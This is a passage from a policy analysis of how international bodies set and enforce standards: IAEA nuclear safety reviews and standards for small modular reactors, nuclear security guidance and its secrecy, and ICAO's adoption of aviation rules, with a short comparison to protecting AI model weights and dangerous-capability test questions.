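The EU had meanwhile put similar requirements into law with a directive of July 2014, which obliged member states to show how they could upgrade old reactors to limit the effects of an accident. According to ENSI, the principles of the Vienna Declaration resemble requirements that the EU and Switzerland already had. An EU member state can be taken to the EU's Court of Justice for ignoring the directive, but faces only critical questions at review meetings in Vienna if it ignores the Declaration.

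EU countries could take this step because they already shared a legislature and a court, which the parties to the Convention lack. France had also begun its expensive upgrades by then. The Swiss amendment would have added little to what EU governments already had to do, so their support for it doesn't show that they would have accepted the same costs if an international body had imposed them.

### Adoption into national rules

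According to Poghosyan, some countries have adopted the IAEA's design requirements as their national regulations without a treaty or regional law requiring it, and others have used them to supplement existing rules. In 2007, Japan's regulator was following the IAEA's standards more loosely, using them as a reference while writing its own performance-based standards.

The IAEA's figures on radiation safety, which cover hospitals and industry as well as reactors, give some idea of how far states accept its standards. Of the 112 states with a published profile in its database, 88 had regulatory systems whose compliance with the standards was at least "satisfactory". Twelve states had improved their profiles over the previous year. The database shows whether a country has suitable rules and institutions, which is easier to establish than whether its hospitals and factories follow the rules.

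### Review missions by invitation

Foreign regulators can also visit a country to examine its regulatory system. The IAEA has offered the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) since 2006 and had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024. A mission takes place only if the government asks for one, usually two or three years ahead. The country first spends several months assessing itself against the IAEA's standards. A team of 12 to 21 experts, most of them senior regulators from other countries, then visits for 9 to 15 days to read documents, interview officials and observe inspections.

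The team bases each "recommendation" on the Safety Requirements and each "suggestion" on the Safety Guides, which are the two lower tiers of the standards. The host government can check the draft for factual errors and decides whether to publish the final report.

Countries with tense relations also let each other's regulators review their nuclear safety. A recent IAEA review team in China included experts from the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

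A follow-up mission normally takes place two to four years after the initial mission. The follow-ups between 2018 and 2022 examined 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85% of them, with the share ranging from 50% to 98% between countries, according to the IAEA. Those that stayed open often concerned new laws, or money and staff for the regulator. A regulator can rewrite its own procedures fairly quickly, but it can't pass a law or set its own budget. The United Kingdom shows the same pattern. A mission in 2019 made 24 recommendations, and the follow-up in 2024 closed 19 of them, according to ONR's *IRRS report highlights progress in nuclear and radiation safety in the UK* (2024). All seven that involved ONR were among the 19, so the five still open were for other parts of the British state.

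The 85% figure probably overstates how effective the service is, because it covers only countries that asked for a second visit. A government that ignored its first report could choose not to invite the reviewers back. EU members cannot avoid review this way, because they must host a mission at least every ten years. For other countries, the IAEA only recommends a ten-year cycle.

### Japan's missions from 2007 to 2026

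Japan received one of the first missions, in June 2007. Its regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which belonged to the same ministry as the agency that promoted nuclear energy. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) recommended that inspectors be able to enter a plant at any time, because Japanese law gave them full access only during prescribed inspection periods. It also suggested that NISA continue its work on accidents more severe than plants were designed to withstand.

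The reviewers were less perceptive about NISA's independence. They judged it "effectively independent" of the energy agency and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After Fukushima, investigators blamed collusion between regulators and the industry. The visit had lasted only six days, and the report described an IRRS mission as "neither an inspection nor an audit". Reviewers invited by a regulator may also find it hard to say that the regulator is too close to the companies it oversees.

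Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, told The Associated Press in 2016 that the government had not acted on the finding about inspections. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan noted that Japan had not requested a follow-up mission either. At the Convention's 2008 review meeting, other countries criticised Japan for being slow to reform a reporting system in which falsified inspection data had been found, and urged it to review how well its reactors could withstand earthquakes.

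Japan replaced NISA with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012. When an IAEA team visited in January 2016, it again found that inspectors could not move freely around the plants. This time, the authority's commissioners decided within days of receiving the final report to give inspectors more discretion and freer access (Insurance Journal, 2016). A follow-up team in 2020 credited Japan with introducing an inspection programme with greater powers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Japan hosted another mission in early 2026 and received the report in May (Nuclear Regulation Authority, *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA*, 2026).

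The missions identified the problem correctly both times, but Japan took up to 13 years to carry out their recommendation about when inspectors may enter a plant. It acted only after a nuclear disaster, the creation of a new regulator and a change in its domestic politics.

### Why taking part is easier than being bound

Mutual dependence explains fairly well why states take part in this system. Reports and visits cost little compared with rebuilding a reactor, and they give each government some information about the reactors next door. Sixty-one of the Convention's 98 parties have no nuclear power plants, whether operating, closed or under construction, but they still have good reason to join because an accident elsewhere could contaminate their land.

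The argument explains the response to the Swiss amendment much less well. If states cared above all about accidents in other countries, the United States should have welcomed a treaty that obliged everyone to upgrade old reactors. Governments' positions more closely matched what the upgrades would cost them. More than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least 30 years old in 2015, and countries with many old plants would have paid most for a benefit that everyone shared. Support came largely from countries that would have paid little. China and India, which were building new plants, gave the proposal some support in 2014, according to diplomats cited by Bloomberg, though ENSI later listed both among the major nuclear countries that had not consented.

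Mutual dependence can even make states less willing to accept a strict rule. US officials feared that the amendment would make their country seem to take safety less seriously than Europe, and that this would hurt its nuclear industry. The wish to keep every nuclear power inside the system also favoured a weaker text. Grossi warned the conference against a "two tiered" regime, and in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov* (2015), the Russian delegate welcomed the parties' success in avoiding a split.

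One argument for the voluntary system is that states still acted after Fukushima. Grossi noted in 2015 that nearly all the parties with nuclear plants had reassessed their safety or promised to, and US utilities spent their $3 billion without a new treaty. But national regulators and governments decided how much was enough, and their decisions differed widely, as the French and American spending shows.

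Other states also have few ways to pressure a government that does too little. Countries can refuse a foreign airline permission to enter their airspace, but a nuclear plant mostly sells electricity at home and can keep running without its neighbours' approval.

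## IAEA standards for small modular and advanced reactors

The IAEA's requirements for the design of nuclear power plants (SSR-2/1) apply mainly to stationary, land-based plants with water-cooled reactors. Regulators may apply them "with judgement" to other kinds of plant, many of which companies now want to build. A small modular reactor (SMR) produces at most 300 megawatts of electricity, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Small Modular Reactors*. A factory can make much of an SMR in advance, and one plant can hold several. Some SMRs still use water as a coolant, while other new designs, both small and large, use liquid sodium, liquid lead, helium or molten salt.

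Rules for large water-cooled plants fit small modular and advanced reactors imperfectly. The IAEA's *Safety Demonstration of Innovative Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, a draft Safety Guide (DS537), gives several examples. Designers of conventional plants have to plan for an accident in which solid fuel overheats and melts. In some molten salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so a rule about melting makes little sense. In lead-cooled reactors, the coolant can freeze. Lead is also opaque, and common techniques for inspecting the inside of a reactor do not work reliably in it.

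### The review of existing standards

In Safety Report No. 123, the IAEA (2023) examined how well its safety standards suit small modular and advanced reactors. According to the IAEA, more than 150 experts from thirty countries took part, and over 80 new designs were under development at the time. The experts identified how the reactors differed from existing plants, then assessed whether each difference affected the standards. *Applicability of the IAEA Safety Standards to Non-Water-Cooled Reactors* (Calle Vives, 2022) lists sodium-cooled, lead-cooled and gas-cooled reactors among the types considered. The review covered more than 90 standards and the whole life of a plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA publication assesses applicability of current safety standards to innovative technologies*.

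The experts concluded that the existing standards mostly apply, partly because they are so general. The requirement to keep fuel cool, for example, applies to a molten salt reactor as much as to any other. But a regulator may still not know how to check that the salt will keep the fuel cool.

The review found gaps at every stage from choosing a site to dismantling the plant. SSR-2/1 does not explicitly cover reactors cooled by something other than water, plants made of several modules, or transportable plants. The standards on safety assessment also needed additions for new technology.

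The SMR Regulators' Forum, a group of national regulators that works with the IAEA, identified more specific problems between 2015 and 2023. Reactors in one plant may share power supplies, cooling or controls, so a single fault could affect several. A compact reactor is easier to transport but harder to inspect and maintain. Many new designs use passive safety systems, which rely on natural forces such as gravity instead of pumps. These forces can be weak, and the Forum wanted rigorous tests of whether the systems would still work under adverse conditions.

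The IAEA plans to rewrite SSR-2/1 in full. Under the project's formal proposal, the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2025), drafters will review each of the 82 existing requirements. They will leave a requirement unchanged if it suits every reactor and adjust the wording if it nearly does. If it suits only water-cooled plants on land, they will keep it for those plants and write equivalents for other reactors. The new version will also cover nuclear merchant ships, but not reactors for aircraft or spacecraft.

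Outside experts will have to put in about 400 weeks of work, according to the proposal's estimate. Drafting was due to begin in the third quarter of 2026, and member states are to receive a draft in early 2029. The target for publication is the second quarter of 2031, eight years after the review.

### The rule for unproven technology

SSR-2/1 already contains a rule for new technology. Designs should preferably be proven in equivalent uses, but paragraph 4.16 allows an unproven feature if the designer demonstrates its safety through research programmes, "performance tests with specific acceptance criteria" or experience with the feature elsewhere. The feature must then be adequately tested "to the extent practicable" before it enters service, and the operator must monitor it in service to verify that the plant behaves as expected.

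This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces the new feature. It can also apply to technology that nobody had thought of when the IAEA wrote it. But it leaves a good deal of discretion, since the designer may choose between kinds of evidence and regulators can disagree about how much testing is practicable.

Regulators had worked out much of the method long before DS537. *Projecting Regulatory Expectations for Advanced Reactor Designs* (Viktorov, 2011) explained for the Canadian regulator how research, modelling and prototypes could help a novel reactor satisfy the principle of proven technology.

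### What DS537 recommends

DS537 gives practical advice on applying paragraph 4.16. A designer should first list the unknowns about a new feature from manufacture to decommissioning, including new ways it could fail and its effects on the rest of the plant. The designer should then rank these gaps by their importance for safety and run a research programme to close them.

Some gaps need a test of only one phenomenon, such as how a metal corrodes in hot salt. Others need tests of several parts working together. A few may require a large test facility or a prototype reactor, because some effects appear only at scale. If experiments would take too long, a panel of independent experts can estimate the uncertainty, but the draft warns that their judgement cannot always replace experiments.

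Some uncertainty will usually remain. The designer can respond with larger safety margins or a backup system that works differently. The operator can run the plant within stricter limits at first, or test it for longer before normal operation. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, nobody should use the technology.

The draft gives separate advice for three common problems, one of which is a lack of operating experience. If a pump has never run in a reactor but has run for years in a chemical plant, the designer can use the chemical plant's records after checking that they are trustworthy and relevant. Laboratories can also age parts artificially, though these tests have limits too. The first plant of its kind may need extra inspections and monitoring, which the operator can reduce once the results meet criteria set in advance.

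A new design may also lack validated computer codes, the programs engineers use to predict how a reactor will behave in accidents they cannot stage. Validation means comparing the predictions with measurements, and there may be few measurements for a new fuel or coolant. The designer can then commission new experiments, vary the uncertain inputs to see how much the result changes, or compare the program with one developed independently. If only one suitable program exists, the draft treats it as a possible "single point of failure", since a mistake in it could affect the whole design. The draft therefore suggests publishing some of the data so that outside researchers can improve their own programs.

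If no nuclear standard covers a component, the designer can borrow one from another industry and add nuclear requirements to it. Independent experts should review what is still missing. A regulator may also adapt its own rules or grant an exemption if the technical justification is sufficient.

The draft applies the same caution to machine learning, which an operator might use to spot early signs of wear in equipment. Any safety claim that relies on such a system needs evidence that the system's predictions have been validated and are good enough for the purpose.

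All this helps a designer build a safety argument, but the draft says much less about how strong the argument must be. Programs should be "sufficiently predictive" and margins "adequate", and the regulator has to decide what those words mean. For example, a small reactor may contain less radioactive material, which can justify less scrutiny, but large unknowns can justify more. A regulator could hear both arguments about a small and very new reactor.

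### More than four years of work

The first versions of the DS537 proposal date from March and May 2022, according to tracked changes in the IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022). In comments compiled by the IAEA (2022), the United Arab Emirates called the planned guide "very useful and timely" and pointed out that no IAEA document set requirements for innovative designs. It suggested adapting SSR-2/1 as a starting point. The agency proposed a full revision of SSR-2/1 three years later, so the guide will probably appear years before the requirements for the same reactors.

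The proposal reached its fourth version in October 2022. A draft for the review committees followed in August 2024, and member states had until 1 August 2025 to comment, according to the IAEA's *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*. In March 2026 the IAEA's list of standards in progress showed DS537 at step 9 of 14, where the technical officer deals with those comments. Given the minimum times in the manual, the Commission on Safety Standards could not have endorsed it before about November 2026, so it was probably still a draft, or only just approved, in late 2026.

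### Whether to wait until a technology matures

The IAEA's 2025 long-term plan requires a new or emerging topic to reach "a certain level of maturity" before work begins on a Safety Guide, so that the guide rests on a well-founded understanding. Until then, the agency should consider less formal publications such as Safety Reports. The plan does not specify how to measure maturity, so the committees that review each proposal must decide.

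Safety Reports, such as the 2023 review, are outside the three tiers of standards, so they do not carry the same international agreement. According to the IAEA, its advisory group on nuclear safety produced another Safety Report in July 2024, on giving SMRs several independent layers of protection. The agency was also preparing technical documents on gas-cooled, liquid-metal and molten salt reactors.

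The IAEA has good reason to wait before writing a Safety Guide for small modular and advanced reactors. More than 80 designs are under development, and a guide written today could favor the companies that supplied the most data and put designs that turn out to be safer at a disadvantage. It could also be wrong about how a material behaves after twenty years in a reactor. Correcting a Safety Guide takes years, and by then some regulators would have copied the mistake into their own rules.

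But regulators have to license the first reactors of a new design before anyone has experience operating them. Waiting for that experience before setting standards leaves national regulators to make those decisions without an agreed guide, when they know least. A large regulator can write its own guidance, but that is harder for a country planning its first nuclear plant, which may be considering an SMR because a large plant is too expensive or too big for its grid.

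Delay also gives national rules time to diverge. The IAEA's deputy head Mikhail Chudakov argued in November 2025 that harmonised rules were needed to remove barriers to the large-scale use of SMRs, according to the Manila Bulletin's *Harmonized rules critical to curb barriers for small modular reactors* (2025). Without them, a company may have to redesign the same reactor for each country and lose much of the benefit of building it in a factory. Once several countries have issued licences under different rules, each has a reason to defend its own rules.

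The maturity condition makes more sense for a guide on a particular type of reactor than for one on method, such as DS537. DS537 can set out what a regulator should ask about molten salt even if not all the answers are known. Such advice needs less operating experience and is most useful before the first plants open. The IAEA might reasonably delay a detailed guide to molten salt reactors while hurrying to finish DS537.

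### What national regulators did meanwhile

Several regulators had started adapting their own rules before DS537 reached member states. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued guidance in 2018 on design criteria for reactors not cooled by ordinary water. Russia had rules for ships and other floating craft with reactors by 2017, and Canada published revised design rules in 2023.

The NRC has since authorised a construction permit for Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium. The plant will store energy in molten salt so it can vary its supply to the grid up to 500 megawatts. The permit covers construction only, so the NRC can still demand more evidence before the reactor runs.

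In 2026 the NRC's commissioners also adopted a licensing framework intended to suit any reactor technology. In the *Affirmation Session*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh called it the first new reactor licensing framework in decades and said it would make licensing faster and cheaper while keeping safety a priority.

Another, more controversial NRC proposal would let a company seeking to sell a reactor commercially use an earlier authorisation of a demonstration version by the US Department of Energy or the Department of War. In May 2026, NIRS (2026) and other campaign groups objected that the proposal would speed up licensing by changing the safety standard for these designs. Supporters see it as a way to avoid duplicate work. In July the NRC's head of operations, Mike King, said he "loved the idea" of agencies sharing one safety case, according to Exchange Monitor (2026). By then, the company Radiant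 was testing its Kaleidos microreactor at full power at a government laboratory in Idaho.

Tests like Radiant's provide the kind of evidence that paragraph 4.16 requires, and ignoring them would be wasteful. But a short test reveals little about how parts will age over decades. The Department of Energy also supports the development of new reactors, including Kemmerer, so the NRC would have good reason to check the department's safety reviews carefully.

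Regulators in different countries can also share work on a design. DS537 advises them to exchange information when they review the same technology, whether at the same time or one after another. According to the IAEA, the SMR Regulators' Forum helps by developing common positions on difficult safety questions, and it also suggests changes to IAEA standards. The agency runs a harmonisation initiative as well, with separate tracks for regulators and industry. The initiative's second phase began in early 2025 and was due to end in late 2026, according to the Russian regulator Rostechnadzor.

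The American company Holtec hopes its SMR-300 reactor will benefit from this cooperation. In February 2026, the NRC accepted for review Holtec's application to build two of the reactors in Michigan, and it expects to finish its safety and environmental reviews by mid-2027. The design has also passed the second step of the UK's assessment. Holtec (2026) plans to use an agreement between regulators to speed up British licensing, but this does not show that the agreement will save much time. Shared reviews could still bring regulators closer together before the IAEA finishes its standards, because the regulators have to compare their judgements on an actual reactor. But if the second regulator relies too heavily on the first, both may approve the same mistake.

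## IAEA nuclear security guidance and the handling of secret details

Nuclear safety deals with accidents, such as a flood that disables a plant's generators, while nuclear security deals with people who steal nuclear material or sabotage a plant. The IAEA publishes guidance on both, but secrecy matters far more in security because a saboteur, unlike a flood, can use published details such as the height of a fence to plan an attack.

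According to the IAEA's 2021 *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems*, a plant's defences have to detect intruders, delay them and bring in guards. Delay helps the guards only after the first detection, because until then nobody is on the way. Suppose guards need eight minutes to reach a uranium store, and the fences and doors beyond the first sensor delay an intruder for ten. The guards arrive with two minutes to spare. But if the intruder has learned of a gap in the sensors and gets past the first four minutes' worth of barriers undetected, the guards arrive two minutes late, even though the fences and guards are the same.

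Secrecy offers less protection against staff, who already know many of the details. *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), notes that insiders were involved in nearly every case of nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. The handbook therefore also suggests vetting employees and letting nobody enter the most sensitive areas alone.

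### The Nuclear Security Series

The IAEA launched its Nuclear Security Series in 2006, and by 2025 the series had more than 40 publications, according to Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025). The top tier is a single document on the essential elements of a state's nuclear security regime. Below it, three sets of Recommendations cover nuclear material and facilities, other radioactive material, and material that has escaped regulatory control. Implementing Guides explain how a state can carry out the Recommendations. The lowest tier, Technical Guidance, includes the handbook and covers equipment and methods.

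The IAEA's nuclear security Recommendations use "should", whereas its Safety Requirements, the equivalent tier for safety, use "shall". According to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), responsibility for nuclear security "rests entirely" with each state. Governments regard police, guards and intelligence as national matters and would probably not let an international committee give orders about them.

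Since 2012 security guidance has followed the same 14 steps as safety standards, with some differences. A separate Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, open to every member state, leads the process and approves the proposal, the draft sent to states for comment and the final draft. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) recorded 74 participants from 49 countries at the committee's 27th meeting.

The Commission on Safety Standards has almost no role in security guidance. Under the IAEA manual, the agency merely informs the Commission of proposals that overlap with safety but does not send it the others. After the guidance committee approves the final draft, a deputy director general decides whether an overlapping document needs more consultation. The IAEA's Publications Committee then establishes the text.

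The manual also sends the top two tiers to the Board of Governors, but a footnote contains a request to confirm that this is necessary. A 2024 IAEA project plan for one of the Recommendations marks Board approval as a step for safety documents only and gives no date for it. The main security texts may therefore need less political approval than a Safety Requirement.

Security measures can make a plant less safe. A heavy locked door slows a saboteur, but it may also slow an operator who has to reach a valve in an emergency. The safety committees therefore also review security documents that overlap with safety, and all the committees have to check that safety and security measures don't undermine each other.

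### Which documents are restricted

Proposals for security guidance go on the Nuclear Security Information Portal, where members of the guidance committee can comment. But when the IAEA asks states to comment on a draft, it is supposed to post the draft on its public website, as it does with safety standards. It has even posted a draft guide on protecting sensitive information (IAEA, 2024).

Finished documents are even more open. The IAEA reported in 2025 that every publication in the series was available in full on its online platform. The agency's public catalogue, *Publications advanced search*, lists a guide to identifying sabotage targets and the vital areas of a nuclear facility. The catalogue labels the *Handbook on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (2002) "Restricted", but the 2021 update is public. No finished document in the current series appears to be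 restricted.

States and plant operators hold the secret details. A later draft of the IAEA's guide, *Security of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Security* (2025), treats information as sensitive if its unauthorised disclosure, alteration, destruction or loss could compromise nuclear security. The public guide explains how to classify and protect such information, and each state applies it to its own facilities.

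The risk of theft during transport is one reason some details cannot be public. More than half of all thefts reported to the IAEA's trafficking database since 1995 were connected with transport, according to Counter-IED Report's *New IAEA Publication on the Security of Nuclear and Other Radioactive Material*. The IAEA publicly advises states to keep routes confidential, but the shipments travel on public roads and railways. In its industry guide, WNTI (2014) therefore asked shippers to protect the details of each movement while still telling the public enough to keep its trust.

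ICAO keeps a finished international security document from the public, which the IAEA no longer seems to do. ICAO publishes its security standards in Annex 17 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. These standards require, for example, that states have passengers and their cabin baggage screened before boarding. But ICAO restricts distribution of its Aviation Security Manual, which gives detailed advice on how to meet the standards.

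### The design basis threat

A plant cannot defend itself against every conceivable attacker, so the state decides which attackers it must be able to stop and describes them in a design basis threat. The description might specify how many attackers there are, what weapons and skills they have, and whether an employee helps them. States normally keep the specifics confidential, because a group that knew the guards had prepared for five attackers could send eight.

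The IAEA's public guidance describes the method for designing a plant's security. The state assesses the threat, and the plant's designers identify what an attacker might steal or damage. They then choose sensors, barriers and guards, and test the whole system against the threat. If it fails, they redesign it. An international committee can agree on this method without knowing which threats any particular country has identified.

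This division of labour suits countries that face very different dangers. It also allows a government to require protection against only a weak attacker, perhaps to save its operators money, and truthfully report that its plants meet the national requirement. NTI wants the IAEA's Implementing Guides to set a minimum threat for nuclear power plants and the most sensitive nuclear material. States would have to plan for at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders working in more than one team, and cooperation between the two. They would also have to consider cyber-attacks, drones, and plausible tactics that nobody has yet used.

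A published minimum would reveal little to attackers, who would not know how far a given plant exceeded it. Agreeing on one would be harder, because states below the minimum would have to pay for more guards and barriers, and states could easily disagree about what counts as "modest".

### How INFCIRC/225 gained legal force

The IAEA's recommendations on protecting nuclear material and facilities are better known as INFCIRC/225. A panel of experts wrote the first version in 1972, and the text received its INFCIRC number in 1975. The current fifth revision, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), is 57 pages long and free to download. It covers theft, sabotage and transport, and calls for stronger protection where theft or sabotage would have worse consequences.

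INFCIRC/225 does not bind states by itself, but several other instruments refer to it or depend on it. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered material for peaceful use during international transport. An amendment in force since May 2016 extended it to sabotage, nuclear facilities, and the domestic use, storage and transport of material. INFCIRC/225 explains how a state can meet its obligations under the treaty.

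A state that wants foreign nuclear fuel or equipment has a commercial reason to follow INFCIRC/225. According to the IAEA, the governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, use it as the test of "effective physical protection" for certain exports. Many national laws also refer to it, as do project supply agreements and bilateral agreements.

Some of these agreements require the parties to follow all future revisions, according to Lackner, so a new edition can change a state's obligations without a new treaty. Others bind them to a particular revision. Many regulators, especially in countries with advanced nuclear programmes, say they follow the spirit of the text but not every word.

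### The revision under way since 2025

The IAEA began reviewing INFCIRC/225 in 2019. More than 100 participants from over 60 states attended three meetings, and in late 2020 the guidance committee recommended a limited revision. The committee approved the project four years later, and work on the new text began in 2025. States discussed a first draft that October at the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications*.

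The IAEA plans to finish drafting by February 2027 and collect comments from states between July and October that year. It hopes to publish in the second quarter of 2029, when the current text will be about 18 years old. That text was the first edition to recommend protecting digital systems against cyber-attack, according to *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, an analysis on the website of Harvard's Belfer Center, but it predates cheap drones and modern AI.

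Drafters are supposed to add or edit individual sentences and paragraphs on subjects such as computer security and insider threats without changing the structure. Where the existing wording is broad enough, new detail should go into lower-tier documents.

Lackner supports this restraint because states will adopt a short list of changes sooner than a long one, and all member states have to agree to each change. Lackner also advises against naming particular technologies unless unavoidable, since the new edition must last at least ten years. NTI wants more changes, including programmes against insider threats and continuous analysis of new dangers.

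### Who can judge secret protection

Because security details are secret, a citizen or a neighbouring government can read INFCIRC/225 but cannot find out whether a particular plant would stop the attackers it describes. In an early edition, the IAEA argued that other states have a stake in how well each state protects its material, especially when shipments cross borders.

According to the IAEA handbook, operators should not take a lack of attacks as proof that their defences have deterred anyone. Outsiders may learn about a weakness only after it has caused harm. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they discovered that two employees with access to vital systems had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium then expanded surveillance and made wider use of rules that require two or three people to be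 present.

Foreign experts can check some of what the public cannot see. Since 1996, the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service has sent more than 100 missions to countries that requested them. But only a third of countries with nuclear material or facilities requested a mission in the five years before NTI published its paper. The IAEA completed five missions in the year to June 2025. It announces missions only as far as its confidentiality agreements with the host countries allow. The missions can help a willing government find its mistakes, but they give outsiders little basis for comparing countries.

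### Model weights and tests of dangerous knowledge

Frontier AI developers also have details to protect, including model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a public 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, sorts potential thieves into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and proposes five matching levels of security. An international standard could use such classes much as the IAEA uses the design basis threat, with a public method and confidential details for each site.

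The comparison is limited because stolen uranium is missing from the inventory, whereas a thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place. The likely thieves also differ. Almost every government wants to keep uranium away from terrorists, but a government that helped write a standard for protecting weights might want to steal them. That is a good reason not to share the details of any company's defences with an international committee.

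Tests of dangerous knowledge raise a similar problem. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, testers need difficult questions and correct answers, and the answers may be dangerous. A developer could also distort a model's score by training it on published questions. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, is a set of questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats, and its developers removed material they considered too sensitive before releasing it. A standard could state publicly what a test must measure and how to score it, while a small group of government testers kept the questions secret.

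The public would then have to trust that the questions were hard enough and the pass mark strict enough. Companies could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Testers from several governments could check each other's questions, but only if those governments were willing to share them.

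## How ICAO adopts aviation standards and checks that states apply them

An aircraft may land in ten countries in a week, and each has to rely on foreign inspectors' work. The Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, addresses this problem and goes further than the nuclear conventions. It requires member states to follow ICAO's standards or report where their own rules differ, and it allows other states to turn away aircraft and crews whose certificates do not meet those standards.

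ICAO manages over 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) and related procedures, most of them in the Convention's 19 Annexes. Standards use "shall" and Recommended Practices use "should", as the IAEA's Safety Requirements and Safety Guides do, but ICAO often puts both on the same page. A proposal typically takes about two years to become a standard, less than the minimum for an IAEA Safety Requirement.

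### A recorder that remembers 25 hours

A cockpit voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls and sounds such as stall warnings. When its memory is full, it records over the oldest sound. The first models, in 1966, kept 30 minutes, and later rules required two hours. On a long flight, a two-hour recording may not include the moment when something went wrong.

Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014. AviTrader reported that ICAO's response included a recorder that keeps 25 hours of sound, enough to cover every phase of any flight.

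Ideas for standards can come from accident investigators, governments, regional bodies, industry or ICAO's Assembly, where all member states meet. ICAO's staff, Air Navigation Commission and Council review an idea before it joins the work programme, according to *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, an article on ICAO's news site, Uniting Aviation. An expert group then develops the proposal. One such group, for flight recorders, began as a panel in 1993 and became a working group of the Operations Panel in September 2014, according to ICAO's *Flight Recorder Specific Working Group*.

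The Commission reviews the experts' draft and sends it to states and industry for comment. ICAO circulated the recorder proposal on 15 May 2015, along with another for recorders that automatically separate from the aircraft. The Commission then considers the comments, revises the text and sends the Council its recommendation, an assessment of the standard's likely effects and a plan for implementing it.

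| Date | What happened to the 25-hour recorder |
|---|---|
| May 2015 | ICAO asks states for comments |
| 2015 | The EU puts the requirement into its own law |
| March 2016 | ICAO's Council adopts the standard |
| July 2016 | The amendments take effect |
| January 2021 | Original start date for newly built large aircraft |
| May 2025 | A US law begins to cover newly built airliners |
| February 2026 | The US regulator issues a rule that also covers smaller aircraft |

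### How independent the experts are

The expert panels consist of people from governments and international organisations, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA). IFATCA is a member of many panels, including those on collision avoidance and remotely piloted aircraft, but not those on airworthiness or dangerous goods. Each panel elects one of its members as chair, and an ICAO official serves as secretary. Under Article 57 of the Convention, any member state may be represented on the Commission's technical groups.

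The Council appoints the Air Navigation Commission's 19 members for three years from people nominated by governments. Unlike members of the IAEA's review committees, commissioners "do not represent the interest of any particular State or Region", according to ICAO. They are supposed to use their own expertise on behalf of civil aviation as a whole.

Commissioners have time to master the details. The Commission usually holds three sessions a year, each lasting nine weeks with a three-week break in the middle. That leaves about 18 weeks of meetings, compared with two at most for an IAEA review committee. This difference probably helps explain why ICAO is faster.

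The commissioners' independence has limits. Article 63 makes each state pay the salary and expenses of its own nominees, so commissioners who displease their government may not get a second term. Seats are also unevenly spread across regions. European governments, including Russia's, nominated seven of the commissioners serving in October 2026, and African governments nominated two. Some countries share a seat. For example, seven Nordic and Baltic states jointly back one of the European nominees. "Expert-driven" fairly describes how ICAO drafts and reviews its standards, but governments choose the experts and have the final vote.

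Industry also takes part in the Commission's meetings, where eight international organisations are observers, according to IFATCA's *How ICAO works*. They represent airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers, air navigation service providers, business aviation, private aircraft owners, airline pilots and air traffic controllers, but none represents passengers. Only the 19 commissioners are members of the Commission. International organisations can also submit papers to the Assembly and propose new work.

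An industry association can try to shape a standard by suggesting the subject, sending an expert to the panel, commenting on the draft and attending the Commission's review. The Convention bars a state's representative on the Council from having a financial interest in an international airline, but the government that person represents may own one.

### The Council vote and tacit acceptance

The Council consists of 36 states, which the Assembly elects every three years. Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council to vote for a new Annex, which now means 24 states. (PacLII's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), an online copy of the treaty, still gives the older numbers of 33 Council states and 15 commissioners.)

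The Council adopted amendments to Annex 6, which covers the operation of aircraft, on 2 March 2016, and they took effect on 11 July, according to ICAO's *Annex 6. Part 1. Edition 10 Amendment No.42*. Member states could reject them before then. Under Article 90, an amendment takes effect within three months, or after a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of member states (97 of ICAO's 193) register their disapproval.

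Lawyers call this procedure tacit acceptance. National parliaments don't have to ratify an amendment adopted this way, as they would have had to for the Swiss proposal on nuclear reactors. A few powerful states cannot block an amendment that has 24 votes in the ICAO Council, though they can still decline to apply it at home.

States also have time to prepare between the date an amendment takes effect and its applicability date, when they are supposed to start applying it. In a typical recent case, the Council adopted a change to Annex 6 on 18 March that was due to take effect on 22 July and apply from 28 November (ICAO, 2024). With a similar amendment that year, ICAO sent states a form for disapproval, another for reporting compliance or differences, an impact assessment and a list of implementation tasks (ICAO, 2024).

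The recorder standard allowed much more time. It covered only commercial aircraft over 27,000 kilograms built after 1 January 2021, almost five years after the vote. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ICAO considered an amendment to defer the requirement, and the European Commission prepared a common EU position on the amendment.

### Ten years to reach American law

The European Commission put the 25-hour requirement into EU law in 2015, before ICAO's Council voted. The EU rule used the same weight limit and starting date that ICAO later adopted, so the ICAO standard required little more of European manufacturers.

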